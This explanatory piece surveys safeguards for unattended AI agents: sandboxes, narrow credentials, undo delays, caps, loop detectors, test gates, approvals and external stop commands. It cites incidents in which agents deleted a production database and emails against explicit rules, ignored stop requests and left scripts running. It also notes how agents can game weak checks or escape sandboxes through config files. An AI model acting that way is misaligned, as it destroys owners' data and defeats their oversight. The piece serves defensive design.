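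Even a developer with access to its own logs has few confirmed examples of agents exceeding their instructions. Anthropic gathered just 52 overeager actions from real sessions to test its automatic check for Claude Code. The set includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted and that an employee or a later review caught, so it leaves out attempts that nobody noticed.

In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point hints at "many more incidents" unfolding quietly inside businesses. This could be true, since companies have good reasons to keep such failures private. But Rose gives no cases or figures, and Check Point sells protection against this kind of risk. Claims and tallies from security vendors are useful leads, but they become evidence only once someone can check the cases behind them.

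Incident databases can repeat errors from news reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the database. The Swedish case could end up in such a database just as easily. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* introduces it as another case of an agent deleting something it shouldn't have, then reports TV4's denial.

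The cases also don't fully show what happens when an agent runs unattended, because in several of them a person was close by. Lemkin was working with Replit's agent, Yue was sending hers messages, and Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes. Being there helped them discover the damage but not prevent it. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to react after it sent the command. If the agent had needed approval first, they could have taken as long as they needed to decide.

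## Limits that make unattended runs safer

A model usually follows the rules in its prompt, but the prompt can't prevent it from breaking them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken. Software outside the model can enforce a limit whatever action the model chooses. In the mailbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent sometimes deleted emails even after the harness restated the user's rule. Removing the agent's ability to delete mail would have prevented this.

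In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion an access control failure. His company sells access control software, but the description is fair because the agent used a key that allowed the deletion.

Limits can fail too, sometimes silently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample harness with a Python tool that is supposed to require a person's approval. The approval check runs only if the developer has supplied a function for requesting approval, and the example doesn't supply one, so the tool would run without approval. Trying a forbidden action before leaving an agent alone can reveal this kind of failure.

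### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files an agent can read or change and which computers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both restrictions. An agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's login keys if it had open network access. If it had unrestricted file access instead, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

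Sandboxes differ in how much they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools run directly on the computer, so Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. A container encloses the whole agent, and a virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it its own kernel, the core of an operating system.

The main drawback is setup, because someone has to list the folders the agent may change and the sites it may contact. The task can fail if the list is incomplete. If Anthropic's separate sandbox program finds no settings file, it still starts but blocks network access and nearly all file writes, which stops the work without exposing the computer.

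A sandbox can't protect what the agent needs for its task. The agent can damage any project folder it is allowed to write to, and can leak data through any site it is allowed to contact. Anthropic also warns that an agent able to change Claude Code's configuration files could add commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch, and advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run. A sandbox would not have saved PocketOS's database if the access key had been inside the sandbox and connections to Railway had been allowed.

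### Restricted credentials

A credential restricted to the task limits what an agent can do on other people's computers, where a sandbox has no effect. PocketOS's key, by contrast, gave access to its whole Railway account.

It also helps to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a program outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent a narrower credential, so a malicious web page can't trick the agent into revealing the token. Railway offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived keys, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

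Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account, with minimal permissions and a live record of its actions. The owner can then see which actions were the agent's and disable its account without locking anyone else out.

Narrow credentials take longer to set up, and the agent will sometimes lack a permission it needs. They also can't prevent mistakes within the task. An agent that updates customers' addresses needs permission to change them, so it can still enter wrong ones.

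### Reversible operations

Railway changed its system within a week of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that people now have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its programming interface. Railway erases the data only when that time is up. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command had made the backups appear unavailable, and Railway now delays deleting those too.

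Crane discovered the loss within minutes, so this change would have let him restore the database himself. It requires two more days of storage, and an owner who wants sensitive data gone immediately has to wait.

A 48-hour delay before a volume is permanently deleted helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday, the data is gone by 6 pm on Sunday, before most people return to work. The delay also covers only deletion of the whole volume. If an agent overwrites every phone number in a database, the owner would need an earlier backup to recover them.

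Abdelwahab's general rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A harness can follow it by moving files to a trash folder instead of erasing them, or by holding outgoing emails for an hour, because it can't take them back after sending them.

### Caps on steps, time and spending

A cap on steps, minutes or dollars works even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues also recommend limits on retries and on the size of the message history.

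A step cap controls spending only loosely. The harness resends a growing context at every step, so without caching, doubling the cap can roughly quadruple the bill. A cap on spending itself is a better way to control costs.

The harness also has to check spending during each attempt, because one long attempt can go far over budget before the next check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that enforces the budget during an attempt and reserves part of it, so that a run that hits the limit still leaves a written handoff.

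Some projects let one stage send finished work back to an earlier one, which then gets a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a project still ends if all its stages share one budget of R returns:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here each m is the number of attempts allowed for one stage. With three stages, four attempts each and two returns, the project can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. Separate return budgets for each stage don't guarantee that the project will end, because two stages could keep sending work back to each other without either budget running out.

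Caps can also stop runs that would have succeeded, as when a task needs 50 steps and the cap is 20. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) argues that a harness should record an exhausted budget as its own outcome, never as success, so that nobody mistakes unfinished work for finished work.

A cap does little to prevent damage that a single command can cause, as happened at PocketOS. A cap on the agent's steps also doesn't stop programs the agent has left running in the background.

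### Loop detection

A loop detector can stop a stuck agent before it uses up its budget. A simple rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* flags a loop when the same action occurs twice within a window of W steps:

aᵢ = aⱼ and 0 < j − i ≤ W

Here aᵢ is the tool call at step i, including its arguments. Suppose W is 5 and an agent is looking for a hall for Mia's party:

| Step | Loop the rule catches | Loop the rule misses |
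|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "hall Saturday" | Search "hall Saturday" |
| 2 | Open the first result | Search "Saturday hall hire" |
| 3 | Search "hall Saturday" | Search "rent a hall Saturday" |
| 4 | | Search "hall for hire Saturday" |

The rule flags the first loop at step 3, because the same search occurred two steps earlier. It never flags the second, because the wording changes each time, even though the agent is making no progress. According to the guide, its code also catches near-repeats, but the code compares fingerprints of the exact arguments, so changing one letter avoids detection. A cycle of six different actions would also go undetected, because each action recurs six steps later.

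A larger window catches longer cycles but raises more false alarms, because an agent can have good reason to repeat a command, as when a coding agent runs the tests after every edit. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeated action as a loop only if it also returns the same result. The paper notes that OpenHands, a coding agent, requires four identical actions and results in a row to detect a loop.

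The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks the last 20 tool calls for repeated actions. It first issues a warning. If the action recurs, it pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Its developers report that it catches stuck loops within three repetitions. On an overnight run, the agent would wait until morning for an answer, but it would stop spending money on the loop.

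Blocking repeated actions doesn't necessarily help a model complete its task. Chen and colleagues tested software that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 25.3% of its tasks with the software and 25.1% without it. The model still proposed repeated calls in about 70% of tasks. Training it to avoid loops cut the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised the success rate only to 25.9%. Similar training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops can be part of the cause of failure or mainly a symptom of it.

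### Tests as a condition for continuing

An independent test can act as a gate that the work must pass before the run continues or counts as finished. In the design by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the agent can't edit the gate. Otherwise, an agent that has to make all the tests pass could delete a failing test.

Macedo ranks checks on a five-level scale, with exact tests first, then written rules (such as a required format), slower evidence from real use, a second model's judgement, and a person's approval. In a public collection of 50 agent loops, 70% relied mainly on exact tests or written rules, and 22% on a model's judgement.

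An agent can pass even an exact test without doing the intended work. Suppose a program rejects any party shopping list that contains nuts. An agent that fails to find a recipe can pass by saving an empty file. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of flaw in their own catalogue of agent loops, although the checks had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to known series of law reports, so it missed fake cases in invented series.

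A check that requires at least ten items would reject the empty list, but it would still accept ten bottles of lemonade. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. When they then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3% of the damaged results passed.

Retries make a weak check more dangerous. If each wrong result has a 23.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five wrong results passes is 1 − 0.767⁵, or 73%. Real attempts are not independent, but a loop that retries until something passes still gives wrong results many chances to pass.

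A second model can judge qualities that an exact test can't measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend requiring the work to pass both checks. The second model then can't let through anything the exact test rejects, though it may reject good work. Good tests take time to write, and some tasks, such as writing a tactful reply to another parent, have no exact test.

### Approval for a few actions

Human approval is most useful for actions that are irreversible or affect people outside the project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends asking before the agent sends an email, deletes a file or makes a purchase. The harness should also ask when the agent is unlikely to succeed or the cost would exceed a set amount. Limiting requests to these cases reduces approval fatigue. If the run has to wait for an answer, it can save its state, notify the person and resume later.

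The harness has to recognise which actions need approval. That is easy if the agent has a separate tool for sending email, but much harder if it can run any shell command. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with curl, a general program for sending web requests. Selective approval therefore works best with narrow tools, or with a shell that has no access to important credentials.

Software can also decide which actions to approve. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. A 17% miss rate is too high for automatic approval to be the only safeguard on an irreversible action.

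### A stop command outside the loop

Summer Yue's messages telling her agent to stop entered the model's context as text, so they were requests too. A reliable stop command acts on the system around the model, for example by ending the agent's process, shutting down its sandbox or revoking its credentials.

A method for stopping an agent also has to stop everything the agent has started. Shutting down the agent Ash's virtual machine, for example, would also have stopped the two scripts Ash left running. An operator can revoke a credential from a phone, which blocks further use of the account even if a forgotten program keeps running.

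An abrupt stop can leave work half finished, so the harness should save progress regularly. An overnight run needs a time limit because the operator can't stop it while asleep.

### An overnight coding run and an email assistant

Suppose Mia's mother writes software for a living and uses the same agent for two jobs. At night it fixes up to ten bugs in her app, and during the day it checks her email every half hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar overnight run with a limit of 20 steps or 15 minutes per bug. The other settings are examples:

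| Limit | Overnight coding run | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Container with a copy of the code and access to a few approved sites | Container with access to the mail service |
| Credential | Can change only a separate branch of the code | Can read, archive and draft, but not send or delete |
| Reversibility | She can discard the branch | She can move archived emails back |
| Caps | 20 steps or 15 minutes per bug, $40 a night | 20 emails archived per check, $2 a day |
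| Loop detection | Stops after three identical actions and results | Same rule, but only within each check |
| Test | Must pass tests the agent can't edit | Recipient must be in her address book |
| Approval | Before the new code joins the app | Before each email goes out |
| Stop command | Shut down the container | Revoke access to the mailbox |

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-step run uses 420,000 input tokens in total, which cost $3.36 at $8 per million without caching. Working on ten bugs would then cost about $34, leaving about $6 of the $40 cap for output. The email assistant's loop detector resets before each check so that it doesn't flag the half-hourly search for new mail as a loop.

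The harness should still state the rules in both prompts and restate them after compaction, so that the limits rarely have to block anything.

The coding agent can work all night without approval because it changes only a copy of the code. If it does badly, she loses at most $40 and has to delete a branch. The main remaining risks are that she accepts faulty code that passed the tests and that the agent leaks her code through an approved site.

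The email assistant has to work with her real mailbox, and its mistakes can reach other people. If it were allowed to send emails and had only the coding run's caps, it could send 20 wrong emails in 15 minutes without exceeding them. If the coding agent had to ask before contacting any outside site, it might stop at its first download and wait until morning.

Approving each email protects her only if she reads it carefully. A draft asking the caterer to avoid peanuts would pass every automatic check in the table, so she would have to notice that it doesn't mention tree nuts.
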